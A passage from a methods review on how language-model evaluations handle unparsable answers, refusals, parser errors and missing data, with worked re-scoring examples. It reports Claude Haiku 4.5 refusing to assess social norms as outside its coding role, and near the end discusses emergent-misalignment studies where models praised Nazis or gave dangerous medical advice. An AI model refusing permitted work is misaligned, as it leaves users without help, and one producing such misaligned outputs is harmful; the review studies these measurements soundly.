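Failures in Tian's data also depended on what the models were rating. In English, Gemma gave no usable rating for 27.0% of the prompts about a human and 9.0% of those about an AI system. Nemotron-Mini's rates were 34.4% and 18.8%. Mixtral failed more often on prompts about the AI system (93.4%) than on those about the human (82.8%). Both sets of prompts required the same format, so a general inability to write a lone number cannot explain these gaps.

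Refusals were most common for moral soundness, averaging 13.2% of replies, compared with 2.1% to 7.7% for the other attributes. This is weak evidence that moral questions cause refusals, because the 12-token limit made many labels uncertain. Overall invalid rates also did not differ significantly between attributes.

### Models that decline to judge

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on 43,200 short scenarios in which one person either helps another or does not. The prompt specified whether the model had previously thought the second person good or bad. The model then had to judge the first person, answering only "good" or "bad". Three models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Phi-4 and Llama 2 13B, often gave unparsable answers.

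Claude declined to judge, citing too little information. Phi-4 began to discuss the ethical perspectives that might apply. Both models gave these responses more often when the first person had not helped, and when the scenario left out the costs and benefits of helping. Pires and colleagues attribute this to the models' ethical guidelines. Claude's explanation is also plausible, since the scenarios that left out the costs and benefits contained less information.

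The answers were not missing at random. Nearly all the models in the study judged people unfavorably for refusing to help someone with a good reputation, and Claude and Phi-4 most often failed to give a verdict when judging refusals to help. The failure rates also varied with the names in the scenarios, which the researchers had chosen to suggest different genders and regions.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 20 moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Two dilemmas about veterinary medicine led to refusals from only some companies' models. Huang analysed these two separately and based the main comparisons on the other 18. Only the two Gemini models received an extra line of instructions to make their answers readable. This kind of adjustment raises the valid-answer rate, but it means that the models did not all answer the same prompt.

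In one part of Huang's study, models stated their decisions in free text, and a second model recorded which course of action each had chosen. The second model could also record "no clear commitment", and refusals on policy grounds had a separate category, which distinguished models that discussed the dilemma without choosing from those that would not discuss it. When models from two families classified the replies, they agreed on 99.3% of those that both had scored.

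Refusals can also come from models that otherwise follow formats well. In *SCOPEBENCH*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models about 3,323 social norms, such as not standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice. The models had to classify each norm as universal or specific to one culture, and identify the country it came from. Seventeen models gave no unparsable answers on any task. Three of the other four, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave 74 between them. The researchers retried those prompts once and recovered no answers.

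They describe the 74 as formatting failures. But a model that makes random errors on fewer than one prompt in a hundred would rarely make two on the same prompt. The repeated failures suggest that something about these norms caused them, or that decoding was so close to deterministic that the models repeated their first replies.

The remaining model, Claude Haiku 4.5, often refused the task, replying that its role was to help with software development and technical work, not to assess social norms. When asked to choose a country of origin, it gave no readable answer for 486 of the 3,323 norms (14.6%). Liang and colleagues did not ask these questions again because they expected the same refusal.

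In another task, the models assessed statements that misrepresented a norm, and a judge model rated their replies as appropriate, evasive or harmful. Haiku had the lowest rate of harmful replies of all 21 models, at 25.4%, partly because nearly a fifth of its replies were evasive. Liang and colleagues therefore left Haiku out of their safety comparison. They recommend that evaluators report separately how often a model attempts the task.

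They attribute Haiku's refusals to its training. The refusals could also have come from instructions for a coding assistant added by the service that relayed the requests. Sending the same prompts through a different service would test this. Haiku does not always refuse questions of this kind. In Huang's study, which used no system prompt, it answered enough moral dilemmas to be analysed, though with some gaps.

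### Clear answers that parsers miss

Some rejected replies contain a clear answer. Llama 2 13B, the third model that often failed in the cooperation study, usually gave a verdict and then a long explanation. In one reply, it judged a man called Wei "bad" for not helping and added that he lacked the qualities of a good person. The parser rejected this reply because it contained both "good" and "bad", and the parser accepted only replies with exactly one of those words.

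Pires and colleagues list this model under the identifier for the base version of Llama 2, not the chat version, so a lack of instruction tuning could have contributed to its failures. But the quoted reply reads like a chat model's, so the listed identifier may be wrong.

Gemma 2 27B failed differently in the same study. One of its outputs was "and nothing else." followed by "bad" on a new line. The parser read only the first paragraph and missed the verdict. The researchers call this output a hallucination, but the first line reads like a continuation of the prompt, which ended with an instruction to answer only "good" or "bad". A missing chat template could have caused the model to continue the prompt.

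The largest parser error occurred in the ScopeBench study. The prompt required the judge model to answer with exactly one word, but the parser looked for that word inside a longer reply. It therefore missed 1,166 verdicts of "Evasive" on Haiku's replies, about a fifth of the total, and the missing verdicts looked like Haiku's failures. Looser text patterns recovered all of them from the stored outputs.

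Looser patterns can extract answers that the model never gave. Tian's first parser accepted number words anywhere in a reply. When a Chinese refusal contained *yí gè*, which means "a" but is literally "one unit", the parser recorded a rating of 1. If ScopeBench's parser could not find the label in the expected place, it searched the whole reply for the words "universal" and "specific", so it could have counted a refusal that used "specific" in its everyday sense as an answer.

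Tian later wrote a stricter parser and checked it by coding 226 replies by hand, most of them difficult ones. The parser and the hand coding agreed on the rating, or on the absence of one, for 211 replies (93.4%). Tian estimates that agreement is higher across all 6,784 replies, at 99.0%, because most were a single digit. The parser's errors included reading "5 or 6" as 5 and "7. Your rating is: 100" as 7.

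Agreement on the type of reply was lower, at 197 of 226 (87.2%). Most disagreements were about whether a reply was a truncation, a refusal or a hedge. The parser's counts of causes are therefore less reliable than the ratings it extracts. Tian was the only coder, so the rate at which two people would agree is unknown.

### The same question with different labels

Models also fail questions they can answer when they do not write the answer in the required form. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) tested 20 instruction-tuned models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. They varied only the option labels, using digits, letters or Roman numerals, and told the models to reply with the label alone. A reply counted as correct only if it matched the right label exactly. The table gives averages over the 20 models.

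| Labels | Correct, MMLU | Correct, MMLU-Pro | Valid labels, MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 63.1% | 35.5% | 98.8% |
| Letters | 42.2% | 22.3% | 51.2% |
| Roman numerals | 32.6% | 20.2% | 44.1% |

The models' knowledge was the same in all three conditions, so most of the difference must come from the form of their replies. Guessing on MMLU would give 25% correct. Ten of the 20 models scored below that with Roman numerals, and none did with digits. A score well below chance is a sign that the parser could not read many of the answers.

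Lim and Lim also removed the text of the options, leaving only the labels, so the models could do no better than guess. The models scored 23.3% with digits, close to chance, but 13.9% with letters and 13.0% with Roman numerals.

Many of the invalid replies were digits, even though the prompt had asked for a letter or a Roman numeral. When Lim and Lim also counted digits as valid, the number of models with more than 80% valid replies rose from 7 to 13. A person could easily read "2" as option B, so the strict rule made these models look less capable than they were. Starting the prompt with three solved examples did not significantly increase the share of valid labels.

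The study's results call for caution because the researchers compressed the models to run on a single graphics card, which may have affected how well they followed instructions, and tested the largest ones on only 5% of the questions. At least one figure must also be wrong, since the study reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave 53.1% correct answers on MMLU-Pro with Roman numerals, although only 16.5% of its replies were valid labels.

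The results are reassuring for researchers who collect ratings on numerical scales. When the labels were digits, 19 of the 20 models, including one with only half a billion parameters, gave a valid label at least 97% of the time.

### Identifying the cause

The table lists the main causes of ill-formed answers, with an example of each from these studies and a check that helps identify it.

| Cause | Example | Check |
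| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing format skill | A digit where the prompt asked for a letter | Change only the required format and see whether the valid-answer rate rises. |
| Truncation | Mixtral's "I would rate the emotional" | Log the length of each reply and rerun the same prompts with a much higher limit. |
| Refusal | Claude Haiku 4.5's statement that social norms fall outside its role | Read complete replies and compare refusal rates across topics with the same format. |
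| Hedging | Phi-4's discussion of ethical perspectives | Have a person or second model record whether the reply commits to an answer, with "no clear commitment" as an option. |
| Contradictory answers | "7. Your rating is: 100" | Search for replies with more than one answer, and have a person decide whether one is clearly final. |
| Parser error | The one-word verdict "Evasive", which the parser missed | Have a person code a sample of accepted and rejected replies without seeing the parser's results. |

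These causes can occur together. A refusal can also be truncated, and the missing verdicts on Haiku involved both a refusal by one model and a misreading of another. Evaluators should raise the length limit and check the parser before trying to tell refusals from hedges, because that distinction requires complete, correctly read text.

Asking the model again is a weak check. It can recover answers lost to random errors, but failures caused by a low length limit, a faulty parser or a firm refusal will usually recur.

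A parser check needs to sample accepted replies as well as rejected ones. Reviewers in the chatbot audit by Wang and colleagues read 1,280 items from the lowest-scoring runs and agreed with the parser on 98.7%. For most of the benchmarks, they read only items that the parser had marked as incorrect or unreadable, so they could not find wrong answers that it had marked as correct. Tian also coded accepted replies and found recurring errors. Correcting these errors throughout the data removed 15 ratings that the models had never given.

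### Model size and valid-answer rates

Researchers often expect small models to give more unparsable answers, and some evidence supports this. Srivastava and colleagues measured how often models followed instructions in simple arithmetic tasks that required the final answer in a box. For the Qwen3 family, the rate was 83.9% at 0.6 billion parameters, 91.6% at 4 billion and 99.3% at 14 billion, but it fell to 93.1% at 32 billion.

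Other models in that study do not fit the pattern. Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, followed instructions 96.6% of the time but got only 35.8% of the answers right. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with 14 billion, followed them less often (88.9%) but got nearly twice as many answers right (69.5%).

The models that Lim and Lim tested vary even more. The table shows how often some of them gave a valid label on MMLU-Pro.

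| Model | Letters | Digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 0.5B | 6.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen 3B | 7.1% | 100.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 84.7% | 99.9% |
| Qwen 14B | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen 72B | 85.2% | 100.0% |
| Llama 1B | 88.8% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3B | 90.2% | 98.4% |
| Llama 8B | 15.0% | 99.8% |
| Llama 70B (two versions) | 32.2% and 16.2% | 100.0% and 99.8% |

With letters, the larger Qwen models gave valid answers much more often than the small ones, but the larger Llama models did so much less often. With digits, size made almost no difference. Training also matters, since three successive versions of Mistral 7B, all the same size, gave valid letters 24.8%, 34.4% and 69.3% of the time.

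In the cooperation study, the models that failed were often the larger ones in their families. Phi-4 failed more often than the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, Llama 2 13B more often than Llama 2 7B, and Gemma 2 27B more often than Gemma 2 9B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed more often than Claude 3.5 Haiku, from Anthropic's line of smaller models. One possible reason is that more capable models are more likely to notice that a scenario is too vague to judge, but the study did not test this.

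In Tian's data, all three models with 4 billion parameters or fewer had invalid rates above 8%. Three of the four larger models were below 1%, but the fourth, Mixtral, had the highest rate of all. Even for the small models, difficulty following the format may not be the main cause. Gemma 2 2B only had to write a digit, which models smaller than it almost always did in Lim and Lim's tests. Its valid-answer rate hardly changed when the length limit was raised, and in English it failed three times as often when rating a human as when rating an AI system. This pattern is more consistent with a tendency to avoid rating people than with an inability to follow the format.

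## Re-scoring studies: how the treatment of unparsable answers changes results

An evaluator who has stored a model's replies can score them again under a different rule without rerunning the model, so any change in the result comes from the rule. In several recent studies, changing the rule reversed the ranking of two prompts or removed most of a reported gain from training.

### The rules and what each one estimates

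Suppose a model receives n items and gives k correct, readable answers and u unparsable ones. Evaluators handle the unparsable answers in six common ways.

| Rule | Score | What the score estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop the answer | k/(n − u) | Accuracy on the items that the model answered readably |
| Count it as wrong | k/n | How often the model gives an answer that is both readable and correct |
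| Guess among m options | (k + u/m)/n | Accuracy if the model had guessed wherever it gave no readable answer |
| Ask again | Either of the first two formulas, after the retries | Accuracy of the model with retries |
| Loosen the parser | Either formula, with k and u counted again | Accuracy as the looser parser reads the same replies |
| Have another model extract the answer | Either formula, with k and u counted again | Joint accuracy of the model and the extractor |

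The first two rules are the most common, and papers often call both results "accuracy". Bradley (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Evaluations*, a study of reading comprehension with garbled text, gives both definitions and plots the results each way. They are linked by

k/n = (n − u)/n × k/(n − u)

so the stricter score is the valid-answer rate multiplied by the accuracy on valid answers. A reader who has any two of these three numbers can work out the third.

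Asking again until an answer is readable can give a different score from dropping unparsable answers, because the two methods weight items differently. Let v be the probability that a reply to an item is readable, and a the probability that a readable reply is correct. Suppose that half of the items are easy, with v = 1 and a = 0.9, and half are hard, with v = 0.5 and a = 0.5. Counting unparsable answers as wrong gives an expected score of (0.9 + 0.25)/2, or 57.5%. Dropping them gives (0.9 + 0.25)/(1 + 0.5), or 76.7%, because it removes half of the hard items. Asking until every item has a readable answer gives (0.9 + 0.5)/2, or 70%. Retries help only where v is above zero, so they don't work on items that the model always refuses to answer.

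### Bounds that need no assumption

No rule can recover what the model would have answered. With k correct answers and u missing ones out of n questions, though, accuracy must lie between k/n, where every missing answer would have been wrong, and (k + u)/n, where every one would have been right.

For example, model A gives 100 readable answers to 100 four-option questions and gets 70 right. Model B gives 80 readable answers and gets 60 right.

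| Treatment of missing answers | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop | 70% | 75% |
| Count as wrong | 70% | 60% |
| Guess at random | 70% | 65% |
| Bounds | 70% to 70% | 60% to 80% |

B is ahead under the first rule and behind under the next two. The two models would tie if B had been right on 10 of its 20 missing answers, so anyone who ranks B higher assumes that it would have got more than half of them right. That assumption is reasonable if B failed on a random selection of questions, since it got 75% of the others right, but less so if B tended to ramble on questions it was likely to get wrong.

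Ratings have no wrong answers, so the evaluator calculates the lowest and highest possible means instead. For example, a model asked to rate 100 items from 1 to 7 might give 80 valid ratings that average 5.0, and so add up to 400, with 20 missing. If all the missing ratings would have been 1, the mean is (400 + 20)/100 = 4.2. If all would have been 7, it is (400 + 140)/100 = 5.4. The difference between these bounds is the missing share multiplied by the length of the scale, or 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. Dropping the missing items gives a mean of 5.0, and filling them in with the midpoint of the scale, 4, gives 4.8.

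Bounds on a difference are wider. Suppose the same model also gives 80 valid ratings under a second prompt, with an average of 4.4. With the missing ratings included, its mean could be anywhere from 3.72 to 4.92. The observed difference between the prompts is 0.6, but the actual difference could be anywhere from 4.2 − 4.92 = −0.72 to 5.4 − 3.72 = 1.68. With a fifth of the ratings missing under each prompt, the data alone do not show which prompt produces higher ratings.

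These bounds assume that the parser read the other answers correctly, and they leave out sampling error, which would widen them further.

### Missing not at random

Narrower conclusions require an assumption about why answers are missing. Answers are missing completely at random if the gaps are unrelated to the items or the answers, as when a server fails occasionally. They are missing at random if the gaps depend only on things the evaluator has recorded, such as the topic. They are missing not at random if the gaps still depend on the unseen answers after accounting for what was recorded.

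Suppose a model would rate 50 acts at 4 and 50 at 7, for a mean of 5.5. If it refuses to rate 5 of the first group and 25 of the second, the remaining 70 ratings average (45 × 4 + 25 × 7)/70, or 5.07, so dropping the refusals lowers the mean by 0.43.

If the first group is all about broken promises and the second all about violence, the evaluator can correct the mean using the two topics' observed refusal rates, 10% and 50%. Inverse-probability weighting weights each rating by one divided by the chance that its topic produced a rating. The 45 ratings on promises then count as 50, as do the 25 on violence, and the mean returns to 5.5.

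The correction fails if the model refuses to rate the worst acts within each topic, because the refused acts then differ from the rated ones in a way that topic does not capture. The valid ratings do not show this difference. An evaluator can use the data to detect that missing answers depend on recorded features, but cannot use it to rule out that they also depend on what those answers would have been.

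### Re-analyses of stored outputs

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a model's earlier verdicts in a conversation affect its next one. Twelve models gave yes-or-no verdicts on computer code, forum comments and meals. Each item came either at the start of a conversation (the baseline) or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts that were mostly "no", mostly "yes" or evenly split. The earlier verdicts shifted the answers by about five percentage points on average (d = −0.17, where d is the mean shift divided by its standard deviation).

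The parser found no verdict in 5,965 of the 84,088 replies (7.1%), and Temkit dropped these from the main analysis. The failure rate was 9.7% at baseline, 6.3% after mostly "no" verdicts, 7.4% after mostly "yes" verdicts and 7.0% after an even split. A chi-squared test showed that chance could not explain these differences. Every comparison in the study is between the baseline and another condition, so the imbalance could bias the main result.

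Temkit therefore filled every gap with the verdict that made the effect as small as possible, and then with the one that made it as large as possible. The effect ranged from d = −0.025, which is close to zero, to d = −0.32, almost twice the reported size. Missing answers made up only 7% of the data, but they can change the result this much because the effect is a shift of only five points. Neither extreme is realistic, since each requires every missing answer to push the result in the same direction. Each baseline reply also enters twelve comparisons, some with "yes" as the target verdict and others with "no". The procedure seems to fill the same gap differently in different comparisons, whereas a real answer would be the same in all of them.

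The sign of the effect is confusing because the paper defines a negative score as verdicts moving away from the prevailing answer, but the text describes a move towards it. The width of the range is the same whichever is right.

Two models, Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, produced 68% of the unparsable replies, which were often conditional answers that began with something like "This depends on". Leaving out Opus did not change the effect size, but leaving out Qwen3 30B would be a more useful check because it had more missing answers and Opus's failures did not vary significantly with the condition. The effect was more than twice as large on items where a model's baseline verdicts varied (d = −0.36) as on items where they did not (d = −0.15). Conditional replies probably come mostly from items with varying verdicts, so dropping them may have made the average effect look smaller.

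Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, tested whether models avoid acting alone on tasks they are bad at. The main measure is the confident failure rate, the share of tasks in a model's weak subjects that it attempts without help and gets wrong. Wang compared ordinary prompting with an external system that made models hand such tasks to a tool or a person. The table shows the results under three treatments of missing data. The reductions appear to be averages of each model's own reduction, so they differ slightly from reductions calculated directly from the two rates.

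| Missing results | Ordinary prompting | External system | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dropped | 64.5% | 18.9% | 72.9% |
| Counted as incorrect | 70.6% | 34.9% | 55.5% |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 64.6% | 18.9% | 72.9% |

Counting missing results as incorrect adds failures to both conditions, which makes the relative reduction smaller. Weighting did not change the estimate, so the features Wang recorded, such as the model and task difficulty, do not seem to have biased it. Wang also let the chance that a result was missing depend on the result itself, to what the paper calls a moderate degree. Under this assumption the external system still reduced failures, but the reduction could be anywhere from 12.3% to 77.8%.

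About 28% of the results in this experiment were missing because calls to the models' services failed, not because answers were unparsable. A failed call gives no information about the model's ability, so the 55.5% is better read as a stress test than as an estimate. *Semantic Apertures* (Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou, 2026), a study of how well models recognise shapes hidden in images, counts invalid outputs as incorrect but leaves technical failures as missing.

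### Two accountings that reverse a comparison

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, had four models predict how real people had answered the American General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a person's age, education and other characteristics. One format asked for a single answer, and the other for a probability for each option in JSON. When asked for probabilities, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B gave no invalid outputs, but two smaller models gave many. The table shows the percentage of people whose answer the smaller models predicted correctly.

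| Model and survey | Single answer | Probabilities, invalid outputs dropped | Probabilities, invalid outputs counted as failures | Invalid outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, General Social Survey | 50 | 51 | 22 | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, World Values Survey | 18 | 18 | 3 | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, World Values Survey | 17 | 27 | 16 | 40% |

Asking Haiku for probabilities looks much better than asking for a single answer if the evaluator drops invalid outputs, but slightly worse if invalid outputs count as failures. For Llama, the two formats are about equal if the evaluator drops invalid outputs, but asking for probabilities is far worse if they count as failures.

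Chen and colleagues also compared the models with a lookup table that predicts the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. The table was right for 59% of people in the first survey and 39% in the second. They argue that because the table never produces an invalid output, penalising the models for theirs can only widen the table's lead, and that their conclusion holds with or without the penalty.

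Accuracy on valid outputs is not an upper bound, although Chen and colleagues call both ways of scoring bounds. If all of Llama's invalid outputs on the first survey had been correct predictions, its accuracy would have been 22% + 57% = 79%, well above the lookup table's. Their conclusion is still probably right. To match the table, Llama would have needed to get about 65% of the missing predictions right, compared with 51% of the valid ones. Haiku would have needed about 57% on the second survey, compared with 27%. The missing cases were probably no easier to predict, and may have been slightly harder, since the lookup table scored 40.4% on the cases where Haiku gave valid probabilities and 38.8% on the whole sample.

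### When the parser changes the result

Parsers can also misclassify the answers they accept. Temkit's first parser had more patterns for "no" than for "yes" and checked for "no" first, so it tended to record mixed replies as "no". On the 75,898 replies collected by then, a second parser that treated the two words alike changed 1,643 readings from "no" to "yes" and moved the effect from −0.14 to −0.17. The share of unparsable replies fell only from 8.3% to 7.9%, so tracking that share would not have revealed the problem.

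In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured how much pattern matching distorts accuracy scores. They gave 15 question sets to 36 instruction-tuned models and told the models to end each reply with "Final answer:" and the answer. A program extracted the answer and compared it with the correct one. For the true result, they used a larger language model to judge whether each reply was correct. Its judgments agreed with those of 11 human annotators on 97.5% of a sample.

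The program can miss a correct answer by failing to find it or by failing to match it to the reference, as when the model writes "2.00" and the reference is "2$". The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of the models lost or gained in each way. The last column shows the change in each model's average rank among the 36.

| Model | Task | Parsing failures | Matching errors | Rank |
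| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | Mathematics | −29.0 | −1.4 | 13.3 places lower |
| Llama 3 70B | Finding answers in a passage | −0.1 | −18.3 | 6.5 places higher |
| Gemma 3 27B | Finding answers in a passage | 0.0 | −28.7 | 2.1 places lower |
| Qwen3 32B | Multiple choice | −0.5 | −23.3 | 17.6 places lower |
| Gemma 3 4B | Multiple choice | −0.2 | +0.5 | 6.2 places higher |

When finding answers in a passage, Gemma 3 27B followed the format almost perfectly but still lost 29 points because its answers were too wordy to match the references. No rule for missing answers would have fixed this, since almost none were missing. Llama 3 70B lost 18 points on the same kind of task but rose in the ranking because many other models lost more. If a parser lowered every model's score by the same amount, the ranking would still be correct even though the scores were wrong, but these losses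 ranged from 0 to 31 points.

The mathematics results for Llama 3 70B also give rare evidence of what unparsable answers contain. More than 60% of the model's replies were unparsable, and counting them as wrong lowered the model's accuracy by 29 points. So at most about half of these replies contained the right answer. Counting them all as right would have overestimated the model's accuracy by at least 29 points.

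To replace pattern matching, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small classifier on a larger model's judgments of whether replies agree with the reference answer. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the classifier agreed with the larger model 93.7% of the time, compared with 73.3% for pattern matching. Because it was trained on that model's judgments, the classifier may share some of its errors.

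### Gains from training that depend on the parser

Comparing a model before and after training is especially risky if the training changes how the model writes its answers. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, examined reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics. Such training often rewards a model for putting its final answer in a LaTeX box. Researchers have reported that it also raises scores on general knowledge tests, which they take as evidence that the learning transfers.

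In one of Lyu's examples, a base model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained model puts the letter B in a box. Both are right, but a parser that accepts only boxed answers marks only the trained model correct. The table shows the gain from training under each of four parsers, all applied to the same replies to 500 science questions.

| Where the parser looks | Gain in percentage points |
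| --- | --- |
| Only in a box | +30.6 |
| In a box or after a phrase such as "the answer is" (Lyu's parser) | +9.8 |
| In a box, then for letters in the text | +1.0 |
| On a line that starts with "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Lyu calls the difference between the gain a published parser reports and the gain under one fixed parser the format gain:

format gain = (trained − base, published parser) − (trained − base, fixed parser)

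For a parser that reads only boxes, the format gain is 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain. Lyu combined 46 such comparisons from four pairs of base and trained models, all with about 7 billion parameters, on three multiple-choice tests. The average gain was 22.5 points under the published parsers and 4.0 under the fixed one, so format gain made up 82% of the 22.5 points. The share was 77% when language models, rather than the fixed parser, read a sample of the replies.

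The fixed parser also missed some of the base model's answers to the science questions because the model had written the chosen option on a line of its own, so even the gain of 9.8 points is probably too high. The 82% is not an estimate for any published result, because Lyu applied the published parsers to replies from new prompts, and some of these parsers were not designed for the tests in question. For another pair of models, with 32 billion parameters and a different training method, the format gain was only 2.1% of the total. That base model already boxed its answers when asked, and the trained model rarely did so unless asked.

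Training can also improve both the format and the answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reported both strict accuracy, which required a correct answer inside the trained markers, and lenient accuracy, which required only a correct answer. Short training of a small Qwen model raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% and use of the markers from 9.2% to 53.3%, while lenient accuracy changed much less. With 2,000 further steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. By then the model used the markers 98.3% of the time, and its strict accuracy was also 40.8%. Strict accuracy alone would have greatly overstated the improvement in mathematics.

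A strict parser can also make a training gain look too small. In *TRACE*, Sun, Shi and He (2026) trained models to investigate why an advertising campaign's results had changed. The final answer had to name the cause and, in some cases, the affected part of the campaign, with evidence and an explanation in a fixed structure. An exact parser rejected any reply that broke this structure, while a second parser read only the decision and ignored faults elsewhere. The first two columns of figures show the accuracy under each parser for the same stored replies. The last column shows what the second parser's accuracy would be if replies in which it found no decision were dropped, calculated by dividing its accuracy by the share of replies in which it found one.

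| Model | Exact parser | Decision parser | Decision found | Accuracy if the rest are dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.140 | 0.159 | 53% | 0.30 |
| With training on examples | 0.637 | 0.637 | 100% | 0.64 |
| With reinforcement learning | 0.317 | 0.434 | 68% | 0.64 |
| With both | 0.757 | 0.757 | 100% | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 (no extra training) | 0.665 | 0.686 | 99% | 0.69 |

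Reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy by 18 points under the exact parser and by 28 under the decision parser. The choice of parser changed the other models' scores by about two points or less, so the exact parser would have made only this model's training look substantially less effective. The treatment of missing decisions matters even more. Under the decision parser, training on examples beats reinforcement learning by 20 points if missing decisions count as wrong, but the two are level if the evaluator drops them. Dropping them makes the comparison unfair, because the model trained with reinforcement learning may have failed to decide mainly on the harder cases.

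### Is a format failure a real failure?

Some researchers count an unparsable answer as a failure. Chen and colleagues think this is right when a synthetic respondent has to return a usable answer. A program that needs a number cannot use even a sensible paragraph. Lyu counts unparsable answers as wrong so that a parser cannot raise a model's accuracy by leaving out answers to hard questions.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues agree that following a format is an important ability, but argue that it should not affect scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, which are meant to measure something else. The mathematics results for Llama 3 70B support this argument. A score 30 points too low is a poor measure of the model's mathematical ability, even if it correctly predicts how often one particular program would accept the model's answers.

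The two sides mostly measure different things. If a known program will read the model's answers, the relevant score is k/n with that program as the parser. To support a claim about what a model knows or how it judges, the evaluator should first recover as many clear answers as possible and then give bounds for the rest. The problem arises when a paper uses the first kind of score to support a claim about knowledge or judgment. Reporting the valid-answer rate next to the accuracy on valid answers lets readers calculate both k/n and the bounds.

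An evaluator's settings can also cause failures. Chen and colleagues limited replies to 100 tokens, and a JSON object with ten probabilities can use most of that. Some of the invalid outputs on the World Values Survey, where many scales have ten points, may therefore have been truncated. The limit does not explain all the invalid outputs, because Sonnet produced none on the same task with the same limit.

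Other cases fall between failures of format and failures of ability. In a pilot for Lyu's study, the fixed parser could not read an answer in 45% of one base model's replies, and much of the gain from training came from the model stating an answer at all. A model that works through a problem without committing to an option has made more than a formatting error, but it has not given a wrong answer either. The models in TRACE that returned no decision may have had the same problem.

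In 2025, Bradley expected the dispute to become less important, because most of the invalid answers in that study were faulty JSON and developers were beginning to offer constrained decoding. This has largely come true for the strongest models on simple tasks, as the figures for Sonnet and Opus suggest. But constrained decoding can still hide refusals.

Refusals matter most for moral ratings. The argument for scoring a refusal as a failure hardly applies there, because a model that declines to rate an act from 1 to 7 has not made an error. The evaluator can report the mean rating with its bounds and, separately, the refusal rate for each kind of act.

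### Incoherent answers in studies of emergent misalignment

Alignment researchers face a similar problem when they measure emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after narrow training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) describes models that praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice after being trained only to write insecure code. To measure how common such behaviour is, researchers ask open questions and have a judge model score the answers. They often exclude answers that the judge scores as incoherent, and report misaligned answers as a share of the coherent ones.

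The filter has a good purpose. Narrow training can damage a model so that it produces nonsense, and a judge might mistake nonsense for malice. But the filter also changes the denominator. Suppose two models each give 1,000 answers:

| | Model C | Model D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incoherent answers | 400 | 50 |
| Coherent answers | 600 | 950 |
| Coherent and misaligned | 60 | 76 |
| Share of coherent answers | 10.0% | 8.0% |
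| Share of all answers | 6.0% | 7.6% |

Model C looks worse by the usual measure, but a user would receive a coherent, misaligned answer more often from model D. Without a filter for incoherent answers, the result would also depend on how the judge scored them. If it called 100 of model C's incoherent answers misaligned, model C's rate would be 16%. The training under study probably also affects the share of incoherent answers, so the filter can remove different questions before and after training.

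In *Position*, a paper on standards of evidence in alignment research, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) re-scored the same answers with different judge models and different rules for answers that fell exactly on a cut-off. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. This test does not isolate the effect of the coherence filter, but it shows that a difference of several percentage points between studies may come from the scoring.

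Gupta and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unusual material. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent responses counted as misaligned, compared with 4.5% after training on toilet humour and similar themes. Both rates fall within the range that scoring choices alone produced in the other test. An evaluator who finds a rate of 5% after training on insecure code therefore needs to compare it with the rate after harmless training, measured with the same judge and filter.

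The format of the prompt can also affect these results. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. With the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. The share rose to 22.3% when a system prompt told the model to write its answer inside a Python string. The researchers attribute the increase to the resemblance between this format and the insecure code in the training data. A judge might also find answers in this format less coherent than ordinary prose. If so, the filter would remove more of them, and readers could tell only if the study reported the number removed under each prompt.

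## Case reports of models left out because they could not answer in the required format

Some researchers drop a model when too many of its answers are unparsable. This also removes its parsable answers, and later re-scoring cannot return the model to the comparison. Researchers often explain the decision in only a sentence or two, and some of their reasons are weak.

### Exclusions in studies of language

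In *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, Lee and Lim (2024) tested whether models know how words look and sound. Each of ten tasks had 200 items, which the model had to sort into group A or group B after seeing up to 50 solved examples. In one task, the words in group A rhymed. The prompt called for only one letter, and replies were limited to five tokens. Most models scored close to 50%, about what guessing would give.

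Lee and Lim limited replies to five tokens and left out several open models, including LLaMA 7B, Mistral and Mixtral, because these models almost never answered A or B. They called the replies "gibberish" and concluded that the models had not understood the task. But a reply that began "Based on the examples above" would have been cut off before it reached a letter. In another experiment, they let models reason at length and used a second model to extract the answer. That method could have shown whether the excluded models had an answer.

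Lee and Lim described the models they excluded as small, but one of them, Mixtral 8x7B, is larger than LLaMA 2 13B, which they kept. They also kept Nous Hermes Yi 34B, which scored 4% on palindromes and 6% on repeated words. Scores so far below the 50% expected from guessing almost certainly mean that most of the replies contained no readable letter.

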